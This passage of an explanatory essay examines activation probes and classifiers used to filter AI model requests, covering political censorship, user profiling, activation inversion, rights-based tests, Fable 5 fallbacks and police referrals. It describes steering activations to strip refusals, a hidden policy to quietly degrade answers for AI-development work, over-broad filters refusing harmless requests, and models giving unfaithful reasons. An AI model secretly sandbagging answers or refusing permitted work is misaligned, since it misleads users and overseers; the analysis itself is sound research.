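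The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors react more to potential collective action than to criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of answering them, three of the four complied and, 95% of the time, recognised that the requests involved no mobilisation. The models could therefore tell criticism from organising, though their refusals did not reflect the difference.

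One explanation is what lawyers call collateral censorship. An intermediary that is punished for letting forbidden content through, but not for blocking too much, has an incentive to block anything doubtful. With a probe, it could do this by setting a low threshold or using broad labels. Liu and colleagues could not test this explanation because their experiment shows what the models refuse, not why. Training data and general caution could also have contributed.

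Other researchers have looked for censorship inside the models. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine open models to separate 24 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet from 24 similar questions about other subjects. All the probes were 100% accurate on the questions used in training. This accuracy is uninformative, because a probe for food versus technology was just as accurate, and so was a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 questions and thousands of activation values, there is nearly always a boundary that separates the two groups.

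Frank therefore held out one political subject at a time. At the best layer of each model, probes trained on the remaining subjects classified the new one with 94% to 100% accuracy. In a similar test, probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing. The activations evidently contain a general signal of political sensitivity, and a probe can learn to detect it from a few dozen examples. The tests were small, with only two to eight questions in each held-out subject.

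To see whether the signal affects what a model writes, Frank calculated the difference between the average activations for sensitive and ordinary questions. This difference is a direction, *v*, scaled to length 1. Frank then changed each activation *h* while the model was writing:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the activation extends in the censorship direction, and α sets the strength of the change. If *h* is (2, 1, 0.5) and *v* is (1, 0, 0), then α = 1 gives (0, 1, 0.5), which removes the signal, and α = 8 gives (−14, 1, 0.5), which strongly reverses it. In one Qwen model, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and all disappeared at α = 8, so the change that eliminated them reversed the signal rather than just removing it.

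After such changes, three of the four models tested gave accurate answers to questions they had previously censored. The fourth often gave invented or wrong events in place of the real ones. Changes along unrelated directions, such as formality, did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the political signal helps cause the censorship in these models.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a more general direction that runs from compliance to refusal. Strengthening refusal made the models turn down many harmless requests they had previously answered. The technique is the same whether people call a restriction safety or censorship, and Cyberey and Evans note that which word people use depends on their values.

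An accurate probe for a political topic doesn't prove that the model censors it, because detecting a signal and acting on it are separate steps. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that probes could detect political sensitivity with 94% to 99% accuracy in four models whose answers to sensitive questions differed widely. A low refusal rate doesn't rule out censorship either. Frank found that refusals in one family of models fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while its answers increasingly followed the government's account of events.

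The censorship in these studies comes from the models' training or from filters that providers already use. Neither Frank nor Liu and colleagues found a probe that blocks political speech. A state could probably have one built without much difficulty, since the signal is easy to read and Chinese providers already have to classify what users write, but the claim that a state will do so is still a prediction. Such a probe would affect only models run on the provider's own servers, while censorship trained into a model's weights remains in every copy of the model.

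### Probes that infer personal traits

Probes can also classify the person who is writing. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes trained on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to infer a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The purpose was to show users what the model might assume about them, but an operator could use the same probes to build profiles without telling anyone.

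The probes were between 94% and 98% accurate, but this was on artificial conversations in which a language model played the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that only counted words and short sequences of letters in the same conversations, and its accuracy was within two percentage points of the probes' for each trait. The results therefore do not show that the model forms an internal picture of its user. The privacy risk remains, because an operator could infer the same traits from the text without access to activations.

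Users' traits are harder to infer from real conversations than from artificial ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes trained on real people's conversations generally did better than always guessing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. Kimi, a large language model asked to guess users' traits directly, beat this baseline only for gender and English proficiency. For age, its F1 score was 50.5%, compared with 52.8% for the baseline. The near-perfect scores on artificial conversations are therefore a poor guide to how well an operator could profile its customers.

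Inaccurate profiling can still do harm. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) points out that chatbot companies have begun to sell targeted advertising, which gives them a commercial use for demographic guesses. It adds that wrong guesses can distort who sees which advertisement. Advertisers have inferred demographic traits from searches and browsing histories for over two decades. Probes would make it cheaper to infer them during every conversation, including those the operator does not keep.

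### Stored activations

Activations are lists of several thousand numbers that look anonymous, and companies have sometimes treated them as if they were. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes systems that run the first layers of a model on a user's device and send only the activations to a server, on the assumption that nobody can turn them back into words.

That assumption is wrong. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts almost always produce different activations, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so someone with the activations and a copy of the model can try candidates for the first token until one produces the matching activation, then do the same for the second, and so on. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested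 other methods on sensitive texts, including medical conversations. These methods recovered text with a similar meaning even against a protection that made the model's answers considerably worse.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* concludes that anyone who stores activations should have the same data protection duties as someone who stores the text. This matters most for training a probe, which requires stored activations, often in large numbers. A running filter needs each activation only for a moment. If the operator keeps only the score, nobody can reconstruct the conversation from it.

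Many operators store the conversations anyway, so discarding the activations protects their users very little. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The Chinese standard goes further for models that run on a user's own device, requiring them to keep safety logs that the device can either upload or export locally.

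The responsible-use section of Khatri's paper on Undercurrent, the open-source probe library, addresses both problems. The project's documentation discourages covert surveillance and the inference of sensitive personal traits. It recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it. Some of this is built into the software. It logs a summary of each activation's size and format instead of its values, and by default it removes the text of prompts before sending results to other servers.

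Operators can ignore all of this guidance. It has no legal force, because Undercurrent's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify the software for any purpose. The defaults may have more effect, since a careless operator will leave them on, but they would not stop a determined operator, who can write a new logging component in an afternoon.

### Testing a filter against human rights law

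Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only under a law that people can find and understand (legality). The restriction must serve one of a few listed aims, such as national security, public health or the rights of others (legitimate aim). It must also be necessary for that aim, and must not harm free expression more than its benefit justifies (proportionality). The treaty binds states, but its conditions are also useful for comparing filters.

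Users can predict fairly well what a filter will block if it targets detailed help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A filter for "harmful content" is harder to predict, because that could mean anything from threats to a rude joke. Publishing a more precise definition would help, but a probe, like any trained classifier, enforces the pattern it learned from its labels, which may differ from the published rule. For example, the users who were surprised by the "cancer" flag could not have predicted it from a ban on biological weapons.

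Preventing mass killing is clearly a legitimate aim. "Harmful content" combines several aims, and not all of them would be legitimate. Protecting children would qualify, but sparing a company embarrassment or protecting a country's image from criticism would not.

Whether a block is necessary depends on whether a milder measure would work. An operator cannot take back weapon instructions once a user has them, so there is a strong case for blocking them in advance. For insults or bad medical advice, a warning or a later review may be enough. The milder measure also has to be available. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had no precise biology filter, and the alternative to a broad block was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. That made the broad block easier to defend in June than it would have been in September, after the narrower filter was ready.

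To judge whether each filter is proportionate, suppose each receives 10 million requests. The weapons filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, or about 5,000, and stops 95 attempts to get help with a weapon. The broad filter wrongly flags 1%, or 100,000, and even its correct flags may concern legal speech. Preventing one mass-casualty attack could outweigh leaving 5,000 questions unanswered, but it is much harder to find a benefit that large for the broad filter.

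The balance also depends on what happens to flagged requests. Fable 5's biology users usually got an answer from an older model, which is a smaller loss than a refusal. But professional researchers, whose work could save lives, lost the most, and the benefit depends on how many attackers the filter would have stopped, which nobody knows. Blocking "What is protein?" did little harm, but it is easier to judge because it protected no one.

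### The operator's right to choose

An operator can reply that it owes nobody an answer. The Covenant restricts governments. In the United States, the First Amendment also limits the government and does not oblige a private company to answer questions. A chatbot that declines to write a pamphlet does not stop anyone from writing and publishing it. Customers who dislike the filter can use another model, and an operator required to serve every request would have to help with work it considers wrong.

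The reply is quite strong for a company with many competitors and a published policy. A company that sells a cooking assistant can surely limit it to cooking. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights even where no law requires it, but the principles are not binding.

The argument that customers can punish excessive filtering by switching providers is less convincing when they have no real alternative. A researcher who needs the most capable model may find only one or two that will do, and their filters may cover the same subjects. Liu and colleagues point out that a chatbot's restrictions also affect tasks that moderation of published posts never touched, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet. Usually only the person who asked sees a refusal, so other customers may not know about the policy and cannot respond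 to it by leaving.

The reply is weakest when a government influences the choice. Providers in China are not free to decide whether to filter political content. In the United States, Anthropic retrained its cyber filter while its two most capable models were under export controls, and the government kept the right to reimpose those controls. The filter was still the company's product, but the pressure came from a state, and states do have to justify the restrictions they impose.

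## What happens after a flag, openly or in secret

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the operator does next. A biologist loses little if the operator sends their question to a slightly older model, but may lose months of saved work if it closes their account. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the user sees | What the user can do next |
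|---|---|---|
| Logging | Nothing | Nothing, unless a later response reveals the flag |
| Warning | A notice, along with the answer | Carry on or rephrase |
| Refusal | No answer, sometimes a reason | Rephrase, complain or try another model |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model, with or without a notice | Use the answer, rephrase or report a mistake |
| Silent weakening | An answer that looks normal but is worse | Nothing, because the user doesn't know |
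| Suspension | No access to the account | Appeal or go elsewhere |
| Police referral | Usually nothing until officers make contact | Explain the messages to the police |

### Logging, warnings and refusals

Logging lets an operator look for patterns without interrupting anyone. Anthropic first used its cybersecurity probes for Claude Opus 4.6 this way, to help staff find and investigate misuse. With Fable 5 it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, flagged or not. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, it did so because some attacks are spread over many requests and because the records help identify false positives. The company promised not to train models on this data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It also promised to log every time a person looks at the data, but users still don't learn whether anyone has read their conversations.

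A warning leaves the answer intact and tells the user that the request came close to breaking a rule. It suits uncertain cases because an innocent user can ignore it. However, it also shows a user determined to evade the filter which wording gets flagged.

A refusal can come from the model, which has learned to decline some requests, or from a classifier that blocks the model's answer. According to Anthropic's billing guide, both produce the same "refusal" signal in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. A separate field identifies the classifier responsible. Developers can use this information because explaining the user's purpose may change the model's response, whereas a classifier may have reacted to a file the user never thought about.

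Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the documentation for this part of the API, lists five categories of refusal: cyber, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. Each refusal comes with a category and a short explanation, such as that the request could enable cyber harm, unless it fits no named category, in which case both fields are empty. The listed fields do not include the passage that triggered the classifier, its score or the threshold, so a programmer who submitted 40 files with one question has to guess which file triggered the refusal.

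If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, but not in the other two. Users wrongly flagged in those three categories therefore pay for an empty reply. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it measured low volumes of false positives in these three categories as of September 2026.

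### Fallback notices

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes automatically to an older model, and a notice shows which model answered. The API returns a refusal by default, but developers can choose an automatic retry instead. The response to a retried request identifies the model that wrote it and includes a marker with both models' names and the category of the flag.

Some answers from the older model carry no marker. Once a flag has made a conversation fall back, the API sends later messages in it, even harmless ones, straight to the older model for about an hour if the developer has left automatic retries on. This avoids running Fable 5 on a conversation that the classifier would probably flag again. Because no model has declined these later messages, the API doesn't mark them, and the developer's program has to check the name of the answering model each time.

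Anthropic considers a fallback much better than a refusal. For many people it probably is, since the older model can answer most questions well. It is less helpful to someone who chose Fable 5 because the older model had already failed. One user complained to Anthropic on X that after the automatic switch they had to stop the answer, select Fable again and retry.

### What fallbacks did to benchmark scores

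Fallbacks caused trouble for the organisations that test and rank models, because a score for Fable 5 could describe either Fable 5 alone or the mixture of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that customers received. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testers dealt with this.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and with each refusal counted as a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first method gave 93.18% and second place, while the second gave 55.56% and 94th place. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5's filters stopped them, so neither score measures Fable 5's own ability to answer science questions. Flags had much less effect on Vals AI's overall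 index, where the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, included the fallback answers, which were given on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 came first with 64.9. Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long tasks for AI agents, separated the two models' work. Tasks that Fable 5 completed alone had a pass rate of 22.8%, against 17.6% for those where Opus 4.8 took over. These were different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the fallbacks lowered the pass rate. The testers also had to search for the switches, because Claude Code recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer.

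Anthropic's own results give a cleaner comparison, because Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The filters made Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 in only 20.9% of its attempts, but removed about 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8. This is probably because the new model's advantage was large on the interrupted tasks, though chance variation between runs could account for part of the difference.

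The evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now lets testers name a fallback model or leave refusals as they are, and it shows the category of each refusal. These features depend on the operator marking the switch to another model.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has also moved flagged conversations between models. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This was meant to produce more careful answers, whereas Anthropic's fallback is meant to withhold capabilities.

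Users who preferred an older model, GPT-4o, noticed the change in the replies and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Answering on request is weaker than giving notice, because only people who already suspect a switch will ask. Users may dislike even a switch to a capable model if they chose a particular one for its manner.

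In February 2026, four months before Fable 5, OpenAI introduced rerouting that was closer to Anthropic's and that customers could detect. Requests to its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex that looked like possible cyberattacks went to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in its developer documentation that this could catch legitimate work, and security professionals could regain access by verifying their identity. It also promised there that request logs would show which model had answered and that the command-line tool would display a notice.

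### The hidden limits of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its announcement described fallbacks for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. The announcement did not mention a fourth restriction, which appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

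This restriction covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were systems for the first, largest stage of training, software that spreads training over many computers, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would answer such requests itself, but less well, and according to the card, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later replaced this passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Willison (2026), preserves the original wording.

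The card listed three possible methods. The first, prompt modification, changes the text the model receives. An operator could add an instruction to answer only in general terms.

The second method changes the model's activations, which a probe only reads. The operator adds a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the activations while the model writes its answer. Frank changed activations in a similar way to remove political censorship, but here the aim would be to make answers worse, for instance vaguer.

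The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An operator could train these weights to produce weaker answers and switch them on only for flagged requests. Anthropic introduced the three methods with "such as", so it is unclear which of them it used. It is also unclear whether a probe or a text classifier flagged the requests.

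Weakening a model without breaking it is evidently difficult. According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, and the company investigated whether these were signs of distress. Anthropic reported no increase in such signs with the version it launched.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the restriction would weaken up to 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, so the share would be lower, but it could still be large enough to disrupt their work.

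The reaction began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source developers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led a project at Anthropic to develop an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can also involve building AI models.

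These critics objected both to the secrecy and to the restriction itself, which would remain even if every user received a notice. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the second objection most sharply. He argued that Anthropic could go on using its best model for AI research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow.

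Anthropic conceded the first objection. On 10 June it told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Early on 11 June, British time, its developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, explained that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card the same day and recorded the replacement in the card's list of changes.

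Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two justifications. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, a ban the company called standard in the industry. It also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve, for example, their AI chips. In the original card, Anthropic had given another reason, the danger of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. These aims overlap, but they would justify different filters. A filter against competitors might catch a university laboratory in Toronto, but there is no obvious reason for one against foreign adversaries to do so.

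Opinions on the revised policy differed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the secrecy had been a serious mistake, which Anthropic fixed within 48 hours, but that the restriction was legitimate even if commercial motives played a part. Lambert added a note to his Interconnects essay crediting the quick change but saying it did not fully restore trust.

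### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic defended its first design by arguing that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with "very few false positives", and ready sooner. Anyone can test a visible safeguard, it said, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time.

The argument for secrecy has some force. Suppose a disguised request has a 5% chance of getting past a filter. If the operator announces every block, an attacker can keep rewording the request until it gets through, which will take about 20 attempts on average, and will know which attempt worked. If the operator silently weakens flagged answers instead, all 20 attempts produce something plausible, and the attacker has to find out which answer is sound. Testing code that trains a large model could take days of expensive computation. To make a visible filter equally hard to get past, the operator might have to widen its safety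 margin and block more harmless requests.

But the people a hidden safeguard is meant to stop are the best able to detect it. A rival laboratory can put the same question to several models, run the code and compare the results. It would also have known to check, since the system card disclosed the policy. A graduate student with one subscription and a small computing budget is more likely to accept a bad answer and spend weeks on it.

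Secrecy also removes the main way of discovering mistakes. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, use another model or report the flag. Anthropic's statement listed three ways to report a flag: a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API customers. A user who doesn't know about the flag has no reason to use them. The operator can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a hidden filter is accurate, because users may not have noticed its mistakes. Anthropic could check its claim of very few false positives against its own labelled examples, but it could not learn from the users whom those examples didn't represent.

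Hidden limits also damage trust in answers to requests that were never flagged. Language models often make mistakes, and a developer who receives poor code from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the model failed or the operator interfered. The same doubt would affect research that compares models, because a tester can exclude marked fallbacks from a score but not answers that were altered without notice. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told is "categorically misaligned AI", because it no longer does what its user reasonably expects.

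His essay also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier with a fallback, as it did elsewhere. The case for secrecy applies at least as well to the filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, since attackers probe those too and a successful attack could kill people. Yet Anthropic made those filters visible from the start. It said it wanted to release the model quickly, which explains the difference but doesn't justify it.

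An operator can also keep some things secret without deceiving anyone. A fallback notice reveals that the filter has flagged a request, but the operator can withhold the score, the threshold and the exact trigger. An attacker then learns only whether each attempt was flagged, and cannot see whether a new wording came closer to success. The user knows enough to distrust the answer or seek another. The notice still makes attacks easier than complete secrecy would, and innocent users would benefit from more detail, but it misleads neither group about what the model can do.

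### Anthropic's predictions

In its statement of 11 June, Anthropic predicted that the safeguard for AI development would be easier to work around once it was visible, and that users would therefore see more false positives until its classifiers improved. It also promised to give reasons for refusals in the API and to make its biology and cybersecurity filters trigger less often on harmless requests.

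The promises were largely kept. The API now has a category called "frontier_llm" for work on competing models. Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August and its cybersecurity filter in September, although retraining in late June had made the cybersecurity filter stricter.

The extra false positives from that retraining came from a different filter, which had been visible since launch, so they do not confirm Anthropic's prediction. Anthropic attributed them to the classifier that blocked the bypass found by Amazon's researchers. For the AI development filter, there appears to be no public comparison of error rates or successful attacks before and after the change. A clean comparison would be difficult because the export controls took Fable 5 offline from the day after the statement until 1 July.

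By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the categories with low volumes of false positives, so any increase had either ended by then or never been large. But few people make such requests, so the rate of false positives may not be low, and the documentation still warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter. Anthropic's prediction that openness would lead to more false positives therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed.

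### Suspension and referral to the police

Suspending an account blocks all of a person's requests, including the harmless ones, and a single flag is poor grounds for it. In the earlier example of a filter for a rare harm, precision was 1.9%, so an operator that suspended an account after every flag would be wrong about 98% of the time. Repeated flags are better evidence unless they share a cause, as when a toxicologist triggers the same filter every day for the same innocent reason. Operators therefore need human review before a suspension or an appeal after it, and preferably both.

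A suspension also does little to stop a determined person, who can open another account or use another company's model. If the danger lies outside the chatbot, the remaining option is to tell somebody who can intervene. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detected a user who seemed to be planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might inform the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

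This policy came under scrutiny after an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence, and that employees had debated whether to contact the police. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It said it had contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

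Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. Later that month, OpenAI told the government that it had loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones. It had also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

In this case the automated filter brought the conversations to human attention. The disputed decision came afterwards, when people had to judge how likely the writer was to act. Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew of the attacker from earlier visits to the family's home over mental health concerns, but a warning about violent conversations might have changed how they assessed the danger.

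The argument for a lower threshold is that a mistaken report does far less harm than a massacre, but the number of mistaken reports also matters. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's users are preparing an attack, while 20,000 others write about violence in ways that alarm a reviewer, because they are angry, ill or working on a novel. If the operator reports everyone who seems alarming, it may identify 8 of the 10 attackers, but it will send the police about 2,500 reports for each one. If it requires a named target and a specific plan, it may make only 200 reports and identify 3 attackers. These numbers are invented, and the true ones are unknown, but any operator that lowers its threshold faces this kind of tradeoff.

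A mistaken referral is also harder to undo than any other response to a flag. The operator can restore an account or correct an answer, but it can't take back a name it has given the police, and an armed visit to a person in a mental health crisis can end in a death. People who fear such a visit may stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot, including those whom a calm reply might have helped. A strict threshold lowers these risks but misses some attackers, and the consequences can be as severe as those at Tumbler Ridge.

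## Giving a reason for a single decision

A probe outputs a number. If a biologist's message scores 0.97 and the threshold is 0.9, the operator knows that the filter flagged the message, but not which part of the message raised the score or which rule it broke. Anyone who wants to contest the flag needs to know both. Examining the filter may reveal which part caused the flag, but the rule that justifies the flag has to come from the operator's policy.

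The cause of a flag doesn't always justify it. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, gives the example of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. A classifier trained on activations gave one verdict when the question was in ordinary English and another when it was in texting shorthand. The spelling evidently changed the verdict, even though no rule forbids bad spelling.

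### Citing a rule

An operator can link each score to a rule by training a separate probe for each rule. If only the probe for growing dangerous pathogens flags a message, the notice can name that category. A single probe for all harmful content does not allow this. But naming the category doesn't explain why the message belongs in it.

A text classifier built from a general language model can add an explanation, but only if the operator asks it to quote the rule and apply it to the message. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, asked a version of GPT-4o whether passages contained harassment or violence, but used only the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", so that classifier also produced only a number.

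The reason a model writes for a decision may not be the real one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In a cascade, the text classifier's written reason can contradict its own score. In one of the earlier examples of Anthropic's combined score, the exchange scored 0.66, enough to flag it at a threshold of 0.5, but the text classifier alone would have scored it 0.27 and passed it. If the operator prompted the classifier to name the rule the exchange broke, the answer would be a made-up reason for the probe's decision.

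The operator could use the same question as a check. If a model that has the written policy cannot find a rule that the message breaks, the flag is worth reviewing. This check wouldn't work inside a safety margin, where the actual reason for the flag is that the request resembles dangerous ones.

### Finding the passage that raised the score

With a linear probe that averages over tokens, the operator can divide a score exactly among the parts of a message. Suppose a message and its attached file have 200 tokens. Twenty tokens in the file have a raw value of 8 each, and the other 180 have −0.5 each. Those twenty contribute 160/200 = 0.8 to the average and the other 180 contribute −0.45, so the average is 0.35, which corresponds to a score of 0.59. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter flags the message, and the operator can point to the passage in the file.

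The division is less informative for a probe with a memory, such as the Iris Cyber Probe, because its score at one token can depend on much earlier tokens.

Even with a linear probe, the highest-scoring token may not be the offending word, because each activation also carries information from earlier tokens. Tillman and Mossing cite research showing that language models collect information about a text's sentiment at punctuation marks and certain nouns. If models do the same with harm, the highest score could fall on the full stop after a dangerous sentence. An operator should therefore point to a whole passage rather than single words.

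A better test is to remove the suspected passage and run the filter again. Subtracting the passage's contribution from the score isn't enough, because removing text changes the model's activations for everything after it. A programmer who submitted 40 files with one question could use this test to find which file caused the refusal. Removing one file at a time would take up to 40 runs. If only one file is responsible, testing half of the remaining files each time would find it in about six runs.

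The operator can then say, having checked, that the filter would not have flagged the message without this file. The test can fail if two files would each trigger the filter alone, since removing only one leaves the message flagged. It also doesn't show what about the file raised the score.

### Naming the parts of an activation

A single activation number usually has no meaning that a person could name. In the three-number example from the first section, the first number contributed exactly 2.4 to the total, but a user learns nothing from that. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large collection. Tillman and Mossing used one with about 512,000 features, of which about 64 were active for each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

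If *h* is an activation, the autoencoder approximates it as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r

where each *d* is the direction of a feature, each *f* is how strongly the feature is active, and *r* is the remainder that the features do not capture. The weighted sum of a linear probe splits in the same way:

w · h = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · r

In a hypothetical case, a feature for dangerous pathogens contributes 1.8, a feature for academic formatting contributes −1.1, the remainder that no named feature accounts for contributes 0.9, and the bias is −1.0. The total is 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65. An operator could report that the message scored high because it concerned dangerous pathogens. But the outcome also depended on the unnamed remainder, without which the total would be −0.3 and the score 0.43.

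The remainder can also matter in practice. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts about biological weapons. A classifier that used only the remainders did about as well as one that used the features, but the researchers did not investigate why.

An operator can avoid the remainder by training the classifier on the features alone, so that every weight belongs to a named feature. Bricken and colleagues did this and found a fault in their artificial training data that a list of raw weights would not have revealed. The harmless requests happened to contain more instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headings, so a feature active on those instructions became one of the strongest predictors of "harmless".

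They also built a small decision tree from three features, which were active on text about dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable, respectively. Anyone could follow how the tree reached a decision, but such trees were less accurate than a weighted sum of many features. Tillman and Mossing had more success using few features. With all of their training data, ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment, although the test set had only 149 harassing passages.

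The two studies had different results for other languages. Bricken and colleagues tested their classifiers on prompts in languages such as Korean and Hebrew and in computer encodings. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one trained on ordinary activations. Tillman and Mossing trained classifiers on English and tested them on other languages, and their feature classifiers generalised worse than simple probes. An operator that switches to features to explain its decisions might therefore make more mistakes with users who don't write in English.

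### Translating activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. For a flagged message, an operator could use the tool to describe the activations where the probe's score was highest.

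Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. An operator can catch an invented quotation by checking the conversation, but can't easily check a statement about what the model was computing. Anthropic's researchers look for themes across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods, whereas a notice to a user has to be right about a single case. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much computation, though an operator could run it on a short passage in a disputed case.

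*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a further reason for caution. Training starts from a language model's guesses about what an activation might mean. The experimenters replaced those guesses with entirely implausible statements when building a tool for a small Qwen model. The finished tool reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the normal version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true, because the two copies of the model can apparently use sentences as a code.

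Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic was already building monitors on tools of this kind, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reviewer can use their output to decide what to look for, but an operator should not copy it into a notice.

### What a successful probe proves

Tillman and Mossing conclude from the success of their probes that activations encode the relevant information in an approximately linear form. This means that somebody can extract the information from the activations, but not necessarily that the language model uses it, or even that the probe found it already formed rather than constructing it.

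A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word in a vocabulary a random tag and training probes to predict the tags. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A small neural network predicted about 93% of them correctly, compared with about 97% for real parts of speech, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence of what the model had learned. A linear probe was just as accurate on parts of speech but predicted only about 71% of the random tags.

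To test a moderation probe in a similar way, researchers could give each topic a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and try it on new texts about the same topics. If the second probe did as well as the original, the original might have learned to recognise topics instead of harm.

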